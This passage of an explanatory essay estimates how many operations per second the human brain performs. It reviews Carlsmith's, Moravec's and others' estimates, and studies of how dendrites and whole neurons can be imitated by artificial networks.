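Recordings may exaggerate the average firing rate because a researcher who lowers an electrode into the cortex can easily miss cells that rarely fire. One estimate is that more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use averages of one to ten spikes per second, and the research group AI Impacts proposed 0.1 to 2. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1, mainly because of Lennie's figures.

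Those figures are for the cortex, and some cells elsewhere fire much more often, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Carlsmith concedes that the average for the whole brain might be nearer 10 spikes per second, though he strongly doubts that it could be 100. An average of 10 would raise the top of his range tenfold, to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Yet some well-known estimates assume about that rate. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and five bits per signal:

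10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. With one spike per second in place of 100, the same sum comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Kurzweil's estimate of 1999 allowed each of 100 trillion connections 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶. Anyone who still relies on these numbers is overestimating the brain's traffic by a factor of a hundred or more.

Several other authors used the same multiplication. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten impulses per second and got 10¹⁶. In 1996, Robert Freitas assumed a tenth as many neurons as Bostrom, with 1,000 synapses each, and got about 10¹². Such results differ because each author put different numbers into the same formula. If the formula is wrong, they are all wrong, so a dozen of them do not amount to a dozen independent pieces of evidence.

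### Firing decisions and learning

Estimates must also include the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. If neurons fire less than once a second on average, this may take roughly as many operations as the synapses do, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. The estimate for synapses counts operations only when a spike arrives, whereas a model neuron may have to recalculate its voltage at every time step, perhaps a thousand times a second.

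How much each step costs depends on the model. For a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, Carlsmith gives these totals:

- The simple threshold function of an artificial neuron, at one FLOP every ten milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron and 10¹³ for the brain.
- A compact model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ for the brain.
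- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through each kind of ion channel, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ for the brain.

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, and he bases his upper figure on it. His low figure could also be too high. The computer scientist Paul Christiano pointed out to him that a program might collect a neuron's inputs for a while and then calculate all its spikes for that period at once, which would save most of the steps. The main risk that the low figure is too low comes from the dendrites. If simulating every neuron took a deep network like the one researchers trained to imitate a single cortical cell, the total would be about 10²¹ operations per second.

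The computation the brain uses for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. In the classic proposal, Hebbian learning, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the cells on both sides, and each change takes perhaps three to five FLOPs. Backpropagation roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, because the backward pass takes about as much as the forward pass. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not wipe out old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this model needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as a network with one number per synapse.

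Some forms of learning are so slow that they hardly affect the total. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Lennie attributed more than half of the cortex's energy use to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If energy use is a rough guide to computation, including learning should less than double the total. That assumption is very uncertain, however, because a chemical process that uses very little energy in a cell can take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate.

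Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning and describes this as one of his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. The brain would then have far more things to update, because ion channels far outnumber synapses.

Carlsmith argues that most of the remaining signals are too slow, too diffuse or too rare to add much to the total. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a type of signalling molecule that drifts through the tissue and reaches whole groups of cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if modelling each one took as much computation as modelling a neuron, they would only about double the total. The argument is weaker for direct electrical junctions between neurons, which pass voltage continuously and may need updating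 every millisecond in a model. Unless these junctions are about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses, they could account for most of the total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as secondary, and he admits that neuroscientists may do so because of the limits of their instruments.

Carlsmith gives nearly the same range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, for synapses, firing decisions and learning. Adding the three would give about three times as much, but he ignores the difference as falsely precise. The matching ranges are not three independent findings. He explains that he began with one FLOP per spike and then noticed that a margin of ten to a hundred would cover many of the other models people had suggested. The range therefore depends on which models he finds adequate, and a reader who thinks that models of neurons need more detail has no reason to accept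 its upper end.

### Updating every synapse each millisecond

The low totals depend on an assumption about time. They count a synapse only when a spike arrives and charge nothing for the rest of the second. Some simulations work differently and update every synapse at every tick of a clock. With a tick each millisecond, the count is

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 updates per second = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second

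before anyone has decided what an update costs. At one FLOP each, the smallest possible total already equals the top of Carlsmith's range. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a synapse with 1,000 updates a second has nothing to report in at least 999 of them.

Whether those updates are wasted depends on what a synapse does between spikes. If its weight stays constant until the next spike, a program can skip the updates in between without changing the result. If the synapse contains chemical quantities that keep changing and affect how it learns, the program has to account for them, though it may be able to calculate their values when the next spike arrives instead of updating them throughout. In their 2009 brain simulation, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at regular time steps and synapses only when spikes occurred. They still estimated that simulating a human brain in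 real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

This choice explains much of the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and the one in the roadmap for brain emulation that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. They estimate that simulating a network of spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that even this seems inconsistent with their own method, which would multiply 10¹⁵ parts by ten FLOPs and a thousand steps per second to give 10¹⁹. Shorter steps would raise the estimate further. Owls locate sounds with neurons that respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, a hundredth of the usual one-millisecond step. If the whole brain needed such precision, estimates that use the usual step would be about a hundred times too low, but owl hearing is an extreme case.

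### A check on a chip

Carlsmith tried the mechanistic method on a machine whose capacity engineers already know. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip of the late 2010s, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP for each transistor in each cycle:

2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. This is because each arithmetic operation takes many transistors working together. If a thought also takes many neurons working together, counting spikes at synapses overstates the brain's useful processing.

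There is some evidence that neurons do work in such groups. In local networks of several thousand neurons, the activity tends to follow about ten independent patterns, far fewer than would be possible if each neuron acted independently. Neurons may work this way partly because single neurons are unreliable, a problem a digital machine would not have to compensate for. Carlsmith wrote that this was the topic he would most have liked to investigate further. Accounting for such grouping could lower the estimate by more than any of the refinements above. Leaving out parts of the brain lowers it much less. The cerebellum holds about 80 per cent of the neurons, and a few people born without one have only mild intellectual difficulties, but it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass, and some human skills probably depend on it.

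The chip cannot show whether estimates for the brain contain the error, or how large it is. An estimate can also be too low if the processes that matter happen at a finer scale than the one used for counting.

### Scaling up from the retina

A functional estimate is the computing power needed to do the job of some part of the brain by any method that works, so it can be made without knowing which cellular details matter. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known attempt in 1988, using the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina has about 100 million light-sensitive cells and sends its results to the brain along about a million optic nerve fibres.

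Moravec treated the retina as a device for detecting edges and movement. From his experience with robot vision, he knew that a program needs about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement in one small patch of an image. He assigned one patch to each fibre and assumed ten images per second, about the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures:

10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 images per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

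By his figures, the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and concluded that the whole brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

The scaling factor is disputed. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar gives 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina. Sandberg objected that tissues differ too much to compare by volume and preferred to compare numbers of neurons, which gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Comparing numbers of synapses gives 100,000 to a million. Carlsmith finds that, across this range of factors, Moravec's estimate for the retina implies between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain.

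Moravec's figure for the retina also leaves out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling that an expected flash did not come, adjusting to huge changes in brightness, and suppressing its output while the eye jumps from one point to another. More recent studies have used artificial networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells. One network, trained on salamander retinas, needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, and another, trained on primate retinas, needs about 10⁸. Moravec allowed only 1,000 per cell. For a million output cells, these networks would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and scaling up to the whole brain would give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

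The tasks Moravec left out probably do not account for a difference of 10,000 times or more. The networks must predict when each cell will fire, which is harder than the edge-finding task he set, but they may also be much larger than they need to be. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the firing of 2,500 cells from a picture of 50 by 50 pixels. A good image classifier uses about half that to name the main object in each of ten larger colour pictures a second. Carlsmith therefore treats the high figures as weak evidence that his own range is too low. The retina is also unusual in that it learns less than the rest of the brain and passes signals mostly in one direction, although Moravec thought that evolution had packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue.

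Carlsmith tried the same approach with the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that roughly matched people on a standard test with 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. The next two steps are guesses. Suppose that recognising objects as the program does takes up 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity, and that a program as robust as human vision would need 100 times the computation. Then

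10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

or 10¹⁶ with the smaller percentage. Other guesses that he considers give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He compares the first guess to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question to which even a cautious answer may be meaningless. The cortex does not set aside a patch of tissue for naming pictures. In mice, the same cells of the primary visual cortex that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements.

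### Communication estimates and a table of results

AI Impacts compared brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of times per second that a message passes along a link in a network. It estimated that the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In a small sample of computers, it found about 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, the lower figure would correspond to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and AI Impacts put the upper end of its range at about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The method measures something the brain does well. But engineers chose the balance between arithmetic and communication in those computers, and nobody has shown that the brain has the same balance. Carlsmith reports the result but did not check it.

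The table lists the main estimates as he reports them. Kurzweil appears more than once because he used several methods. In his 2005 book, he based his functional estimates on programs that imitated parts of the hearing system and the cerebellum. His mechanistic figure in the same book was an upper bound for simulating an individual's personality, with 1,000 calculations per spike to cover what happens in the dendrites. Eric Drexler, who writes about future technology, compared the brain with programs for image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

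| Estimate | Year | Method | Operations per second | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Functional (retina) | 10¹⁴ | Calculations |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Mechanistic | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Calculations |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Functional (hearing, cerebellum) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Calculations |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Mechanistic, upper bound | 10¹⁹ | Calculations |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Mechanistic (spiking network) | 10¹⁸ | FLOPs |
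| Sarpeshkar | 2010 | Mechanistic, lower bound | 6 × 10¹⁶ | FLOPs |
| Dettmers | 2015 | Mechanistic, lower bound | 10²¹ | FLOPs |
| Drexler | 2019 | Functional (deep learning) | 10¹⁵ is sufficient | FLOPs |
| AI Impacts | By 2020 | Communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | FLOPs |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | FLOPs |

The estimates use different units. Moravec's "calculation" is a step in a vision program, while Kurzweil's can be whatever a connection between neurons does in 1/200 of a second. A tenfold difference between two rows may therefore not be meaningful, although a millionfold difference is.

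The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s appears in several places, but this repetition does not make it more certain, because they all rely on the same investigation. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises that investigation, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his analysis for her research on when developers will be able to train various kinds of AI system.

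### "Enough", "required" and "equivalent"

Carlsmith estimates how much computation is probably enough to do the brain's tasks, while Dettmers estimates a lower bound on the computation the brain itself does. Both could be right if much of the brain's activity is unnecessary for a machine that does the same tasks in another way. They conflict only when Dettmers infers that AI will need as much computation as the brain uses, and he bases his forecast for this century on that inference.

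As with the bricks for the bridge, an amount of computation that is enough for a task may be far more than the task requires. The brain can be extremely inefficient at tasks it did not evolve for. For example, multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes an enormous number of spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Christiano expects that for at least some other tasks, the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain's resources. If so, the amount that is enough would be close to the amount required, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

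It is also much easier to show that an amount of computation is enough, which would take only one working example, than to prove that more is required, which means ruling out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Carlsmith puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He presents this as a personal judgement, based partly on physical limits.

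"Equivalent" is vaguer still. Carlsmith separates four things that people might mean when they say that a computer is equivalent to the brain:

- It has the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method at all. This is a clear question, but studying the brain cannot answer it, because another method might need less.
- It has the FLOP/s needed to perform those tasks in a way that resembles the brain's. The answer depends on how close the resemblance must be. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures run from 10¹⁵ for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules, and the word "equivalent" does not tell anyone where to stop.
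- It has the FLOP/s needed by a system that engineers could actually find. A very small program might do everything a person does and yet be impossible to discover by any realistic training process, so this meaning brings in questions about training methods and data.
- It has the same rating that the brain would have if the brain were a computer. A chip has a rating because its designers built it to carry out defined operations. Carlsmith thinks that any attempt to do the same for the brain either turns back into a question about tasks or resemblance, or raises new problems of its own.

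A headline claim that a new chip "equals the human brain" usually relies on an estimate of how many operations per second would be enough for the brain's tasks, presented as a rating of the brain itself. This overestimates the chip, which still needs the right software, and may overestimate the brain too.

### What a simulation of the human brain needs

Researchers who want to simulate the brain have to choose a level of detail and find a machine that can run the simulation. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants placed the necessary level between a network of spiking neurons, which would require 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a model of the cell's metabolism, which would require 10²⁵. They were probably more interested in close copies of the brain than most neuroscientists are. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for very detailed brain simulations, has estimated that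 such a simulation of the whole brain would require about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and one that includes its molecules about 4 × 10²⁹.

Hardware has since reached the lower estimates. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes feasibility studies on large clusters of graphics processors that approached the scale of the human brain, using simplified neurons and synapses. A single processor can now simulate an insect's entire nervous system. According to the report, the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains are memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips, and no longer raw processing power.

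By a rough calculation, storing the brain's synaptic weights would take far more of Nvidia's Rubin chips than matching its operations per second. At their peak rate for running models, two chips would supply the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at the top of Carlsmith's range, though only in four-bit arithmetic. But if each synaptic weight takes up four bytes, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 400 to 4,000 terabytes, or about 1,400 to 14,000 chips at 288 gigabytes per chip. Storing each weight in a single byte would still take about 350 to 3,500 chips.

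Reading the weights also limits a simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond. A Rubin chip can move about 22 gigabytes in that time, less than a tenth of what its memory holds. To run as fast as a living brain, the simulation would have to spread its weights over 18,000 to 180,000 chips. A simulation that reads a weight only when a spike arrives avoids most of this reading, but it must deliver each spike to thousands of synapses, many of them stored on other chips, so the processors may spend much of their time waiting for messages. For this kind of work, a comparison in FLOP/s makes the machine look much closer to the brain than it is, because synapses store their own weights.

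More memory would not be enough to make the model behave like a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating every neuron with the Hodgkin–Huxley model would take less than 10⁹ FLOP/s, which an ordinary phone can supply. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 models based on the map could reproduce specific behaviours.

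The modellers lack data. A wiring map shows which cells connect, but little about how strong the connections are or which receptors and ion channels are involved. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and researchers seldom have a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual. A large enough computer cluster can therefore run a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, but most of the simulation's settings are guesses. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful model must include, and they propose to answer it in worms, fish larvae and flies before anyone attempts to model a mammal's brain.

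## How much of a neuron's detail has to be counted

The dendrites are the part of a neuron that could most change an estimate of the brain's processing. Carlsmith's low figures assume that a neuron only adds up its inputs, while the figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s assumes that modelling each neuron takes a deep network (several layers of artificial neurons). Which estimate is closer depends on what the dendrites do with the inputs before they reach the cell body.

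### Local spikes in the branches

A pyramidal neuron has short dendrites that spread sideways from the base of its cell body, and a long trunk that rises from the top and divides into many branches. According to *Local processors*, a 2026 review of dendrites and AI, the two regions receive different inputs and combine them differently. Voltage changes weaken as they travel along a thin branch, so synapses close together on one branch affect each other strongly but barely interact with those on distant branches. Each branch can therefore process its inputs semi-independently.

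Much of this processing depends on a receptor called NMDA. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex have two main types of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds to them. NMDA receptors need glutamate too, but at the resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks most of their channels, and the voltage has to rise before the ion leaves. A standard equation gives the unblocked share at a voltage of V millivolts:

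unblocked share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.062V) / 3.57)

About 4 per cent of the channels are unblocked at −70 millivolts, 23 per cent at −40 and 51 per cent at −20. Each channel that opens raises the voltage, which unblocks more channels nearby. If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, this feedback produces a local spike that can last for tens of milliseconds.

*Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a modelling study from 2018, estimated that about 20 synapses on one branch have to be active at once to set off an NMDA spike. A human cell in the model could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at the same time, compared with about 14 in a rat cell. The researchers proposed this count as an index of a neuron's complexity and considered it a lower bound, because more branches could act separately if their spikes came at different times.

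A branch can also respond to the order in which its inputs arrive. In a simulation of a mouse neuron, nine synapses along one branch affected the cell body differently when they fired from the tip inwards than when they fired outwards. A neuron that only added its inputs, regardless of place or time, would respond the same way to both sequences.

### Exclusive-or in a single cell

The exclusive-or function (XOR) is a standard test of what a unit can compute. It takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one is active, and 0 otherwise.

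A neuron that fires when the weighted total of its two inputs exceeds a threshold θ cannot compute XOR. It must not fire when it has no input, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least as large as θ, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs arrive. Artificial networks usually solve this with an extra layer.

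In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported a dendritic spike that offers another solution. They recorded from pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex, in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, explains that these calcium-dependent spikes, unlike ordinary ones, were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and became smaller as the input grew stronger.

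Suppose one active input brings a branch just to its threshold and causes a local spike of height 1, while two active inputs together cause a spike of height 0.2. If the cell body fires whenever the height exceeds 0.5, the neuron computes XOR. According to *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Gidon's group recorded the shrinking response in human cells but demonstrated XOR in a computer model based on the recordings. No one knows whether neurons in a working brain use the response this way.

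The headline of Neuroscience News' *Newly identified dendritic action potentials give humans unique brain power* goes well beyond that evidence. Other features of human dendrites are less distinctive. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that a synapse's distance from the main trunk determines how much input it takes before the cell's response stops being a simple sum of its inputs, and that rodent neurons follow similar rules.

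The XOR result also adds very little to an estimate of the brain's operations. Since an ordinary network can compute XOR with three artificial neurons, one might be tempted to count each such branch as three. But a single artificial neuron can do it if its function f rises and then falls. With both weights set to 1, the total x is 0, 1 or 2, and

f(x) = x(2 − x)

gives 0, 1 and 0. This takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Gidon's finding is a good reason to use a different function in a model of a branch, but not to expect the model to need much more computing power.

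### A deep network that imitates one cell

A neuron with thousands of synapses might compute functions much harder than XOR. David Beniaguev, working with Segev and London, looked for an artificial network that could replace a whole neuron. They published the experiment in 2021, and Beniaguev reprinted it in his doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

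The researchers simulated the cell using a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with equations for the currents in every part of its dendrites. They fed it random spikes for the equivalent of more than 200 hours and recorded its output. Then they trained artificial networks to predict, for every millisecond, whether the cell would fire.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They counted 0.9910 as good enough.

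They trained 137 networks. Those that passed for the complete cell had five to eight layers. One had seven layers of 128 artificial neurons and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Its total of 896 is roughly the "1,000 artificial neurons" of the popular accounts. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors and adjusted the input to keep the firing rate the same, a single layer of 128 was enough, with 43 milliseconds of input. Only one artificial neuron was needed to match an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up its inputs, lets the total fade and fires at a threshold.

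This comparison is the most informative part of the study because it shows that most of the need for depth comes from one type of receptor. The size of the network is much weaker evidence about how many operations a neuron performs. Beniaguev and his colleagues called it an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller network. They suggested that the bound might be fairly tight, since the method had found a very simple network for the simple neuron.

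But that simple case shows how wasteful the method can be. The network for the integrate-and-fire neuron had a separate weight for each of 100 synapses at each of the last 80 milliseconds, which makes 8,000 weights. Using all of them every millisecond takes

8,000 weights × 2 FLOPs × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s

The neuron is only a running total that fades. A program can simulate it directly with perhaps five operations per millisecond, plus one addition for each arriving spike, which comes to something like 5,000 FLOP/s. The imitation therefore uses about 3,000 times as much computation as the direct simulation.

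The result also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel reproduced the output of a model pyramidal neuron with two layers, one for the branches and one for the cell body. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, such earlier studies tried to match the average firing rate, whereas Beniaguev's group tried to match the timing of each spike. Two layers may be enough if the brain mostly uses firing rates, but models should be tested on spike timing if the brain uses exact timing throughout. Timing clearly matters in some circuits, such as those owls use to locate sounds, but that does not show how much of the cortex depends on it.

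### The same task with a few thousand parameters

Aaron Spieler and colleagues showed that the bound was not tight. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), they designed an artificial neuron with memory variables that fade at different speeds and a strongly nonlinear way of combining inputs, two properties they thought a cortical cell needed. One version matched the spikes of a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron to the millisecond. It had a few thousand parameters, while the convolutional networks in the earlier work needed millions.

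The saving is plausible because the two kinds of model handle time differently. Beniaguev's networks keep no memory from one step to the next, so at each step they reprocess the recent input, with separate weights for each moment. A variable that decays gradually can carry the same information forward as a single number.

Spieler's group still had to include nonlinear processing and several kinds of memory in their model, so their result doesn't support treating a neuron as a simple adder. These features were also useful for more than imitating a cell. On Pathfinder-X, a test in which a program receives a picture as a long sequence of pixels and decides whether a path connects two points, the model was right more than 70 per cent of the time. Many models based on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, fail to learn that task at all. The detail inside a neuron may well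 perform valuable computation, which a fairly small program can also perform.

### Human and rat neurons

The cell in the 2021 experiment was a rat's, and human neurons are bigger. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, reports that the dendrites of a pyramidal neuron in layers 2 and 3 have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues tested whether human cells are also harder to imitate. The journal PNAS published the study in 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*.

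The team built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, using the shapes of real cells from layers 2 to 6. Instead of enlarging a network until it could imitate a cell, they gave every cell the same network, with three layers of 128 artificial neurons, and measured how well it did. They converted the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index (FCI):

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

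The denominator is always 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The network reached an AUC of 0.99277 for one of the human cells, so the index was log₁₀(7.23) / 2, or about 0.43.

The average was 0.3803 for the human cells and 0.2244 for the rat cells, which convert back to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. Both are close to a perfect 1, but the cells fired only about once a second, so nearly every millisecond was silent. About six in every thousand silent milliseconds scored higher than a typical real spike in the human cells, compared with about three in the rat cells, so by that measure the human cells were twice as hard to predict.

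Aizenbud and colleagues compared the index with 58 features of the cells' shapes. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor and accounted for 74 per cent of the variation. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81 per cent. The number of such branches accounted for only 29 per cent. The index was highest in layers 2 and 3 in the human cells, where those layers are unusually thick, and in layer 5 in the rat cells.

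The human models differed from the rat models in shape, but the team also gave them stronger NMDA currents that rose more steeply with voltage. When the team used rat synapses in all 24 models, the gap between the species shrank but remained statistically significant. Part of the human advantage therefore depends on measurements of human receptors, and Aizenbud and colleagues cite one study whose results conflict with those measurements.

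There are reasons not to read the index as a measure of computing power. The models' dendrites had NMDA receptors but none of the voltage-driven channels that produce Gidon's calcium spikes, because the researchers did not have enough data to model them. Leaving them out could make the human cells look simpler than they are. The index also depends on the test network, since a more capable one would give every cell a lower value. But the ranking of the cells stayed almost the same when the team used networks of other depths. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, also reports that networks at every depth tested predicted an example human cell less accurately than a rat one.

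The models had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so a longer dendrite gave the test network more inputs to process. Some of the extra difficulty may come from that alone. An estimate based on the number of synapses in the human brain already includes those inputs, so multiplying it by the cell's complexity would count them twice.

The released scores also cast some doubt on the claim that a human neuron is equivalent to a deep network, which The Brighter Side of News' *Human brain cells may be far more powerful computers than scientists thought* repeated. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the team's data page, lists an AUC above 0.992 for every human cell. The passing score in 2021 was 0.9910. By that standard, a three-layer network would have been good enough for all of them, even though a rat cell had earlier seemed to need at least five layers.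 The two experiments used different dendrites and inputs, so this does not overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that the number of layers needed depends heavily on how the researchers set up the model.

### From one cell to the whole brain

These findings can be turned into rough totals for the brain. In the networks, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, or 2,000 FLOPs per second. The count of parameters for each model is approximate:

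- For the 2021 networks, "millions" might mean 10 million, which gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron.
- The 2026 test networks take up 59 megabytes each, at four bytes per number, so they have about 15 million parameters. That gives 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
- For Spieler's model, 5,000 parameters give 10⁷ FLOP/s.
- If a neuron is a cell body plus 25 independent branches, and each is a simple threshold unit at Carlsmith's low cost of 100 FLOP/s, the neuron takes 2,600 FLOP/s.

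| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Whole brain (86 billion neurons) | Cortex only (16 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit | 100 | 9 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| Cell body and 25 branches | 2,600 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Spieler's leaky memory neuron | 10⁷ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network (2021) | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Test network (2026) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ |

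The top two rows cover only the decisions about when to fire, so the computation for arriving spikes has to be added to them. The cortex column is fairer for the other rows, because most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum. These typically have only about four short dendrites, and nobody has shown that modeling them takes anything like a deep network.

The 2026 study does not raise the total to account for the greater complexity of human neurons. The researchers used networks of the same size for both species, so a rat neuron gets the same figure as a human one. A human neuron may need a larger network to reach the same accuracy, but the index doesn't show how much larger. Multiplying a brain estimate by the ratio of the two index values (0.3803 / 0.2244, or about 1.7) would be meaningless, because the index is a logarithm of prediction errors.

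Spieler's result changes the estimate much more than the others do. Once a model with a few thousand parameters can reproduce a simulated neuron's behavior, there is little reason to assume that dendrites require 10²¹ FLOP/s. The smaller model brings the total for the cortex to about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range, and for the whole brain to about 10¹⁸. The estimate could fall further if someone finds a smaller model. It could also be too low, because all these networks copied simulations of cells, and a living neuron could do something useful that the simulations leave out.

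Another reason to doubt large multipliers is that branches need their own connections. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 paper, explains how to compare networks with and without dendrites fairly. A layer of eight ordinary artificial neurons with eight inputs each has 64 connections, and so does a layer of four neurons with four branches each and four inputs per branch. The second layer has 16 branches, but it doesn't take four times as much computation, because most of the arithmetic is in the connections. Carlsmith's method starts from the synapses, so it already counts most of that arithmetic.

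### Neuromodulators, glia and gap junctions

Carlsmith's rule is to count only signals between cells, which excludes most of a neuron's chemistry. The cell makes thousands of kinds of protein to repair itself and stay alive, and a machine with its own power supply doesn't need them.

The rule is convincing, but those signals include more than spikes at synapses. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how readily neurons fire or how quickly they learn. Glia release and absorb chemicals that affect nearby synapses. Gap junctions, which Carlsmith left out of his total, pass electrical signals directly between neurons.

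Some generous assumptions show what these might add. The brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Suppose a program keeps track of 100 chemicals in each cubic millimetre, and updates each one a thousand times a second at a cost of ten FLOPs:

1.2 × 10⁶ × 100 × 1,000 × 10 = 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

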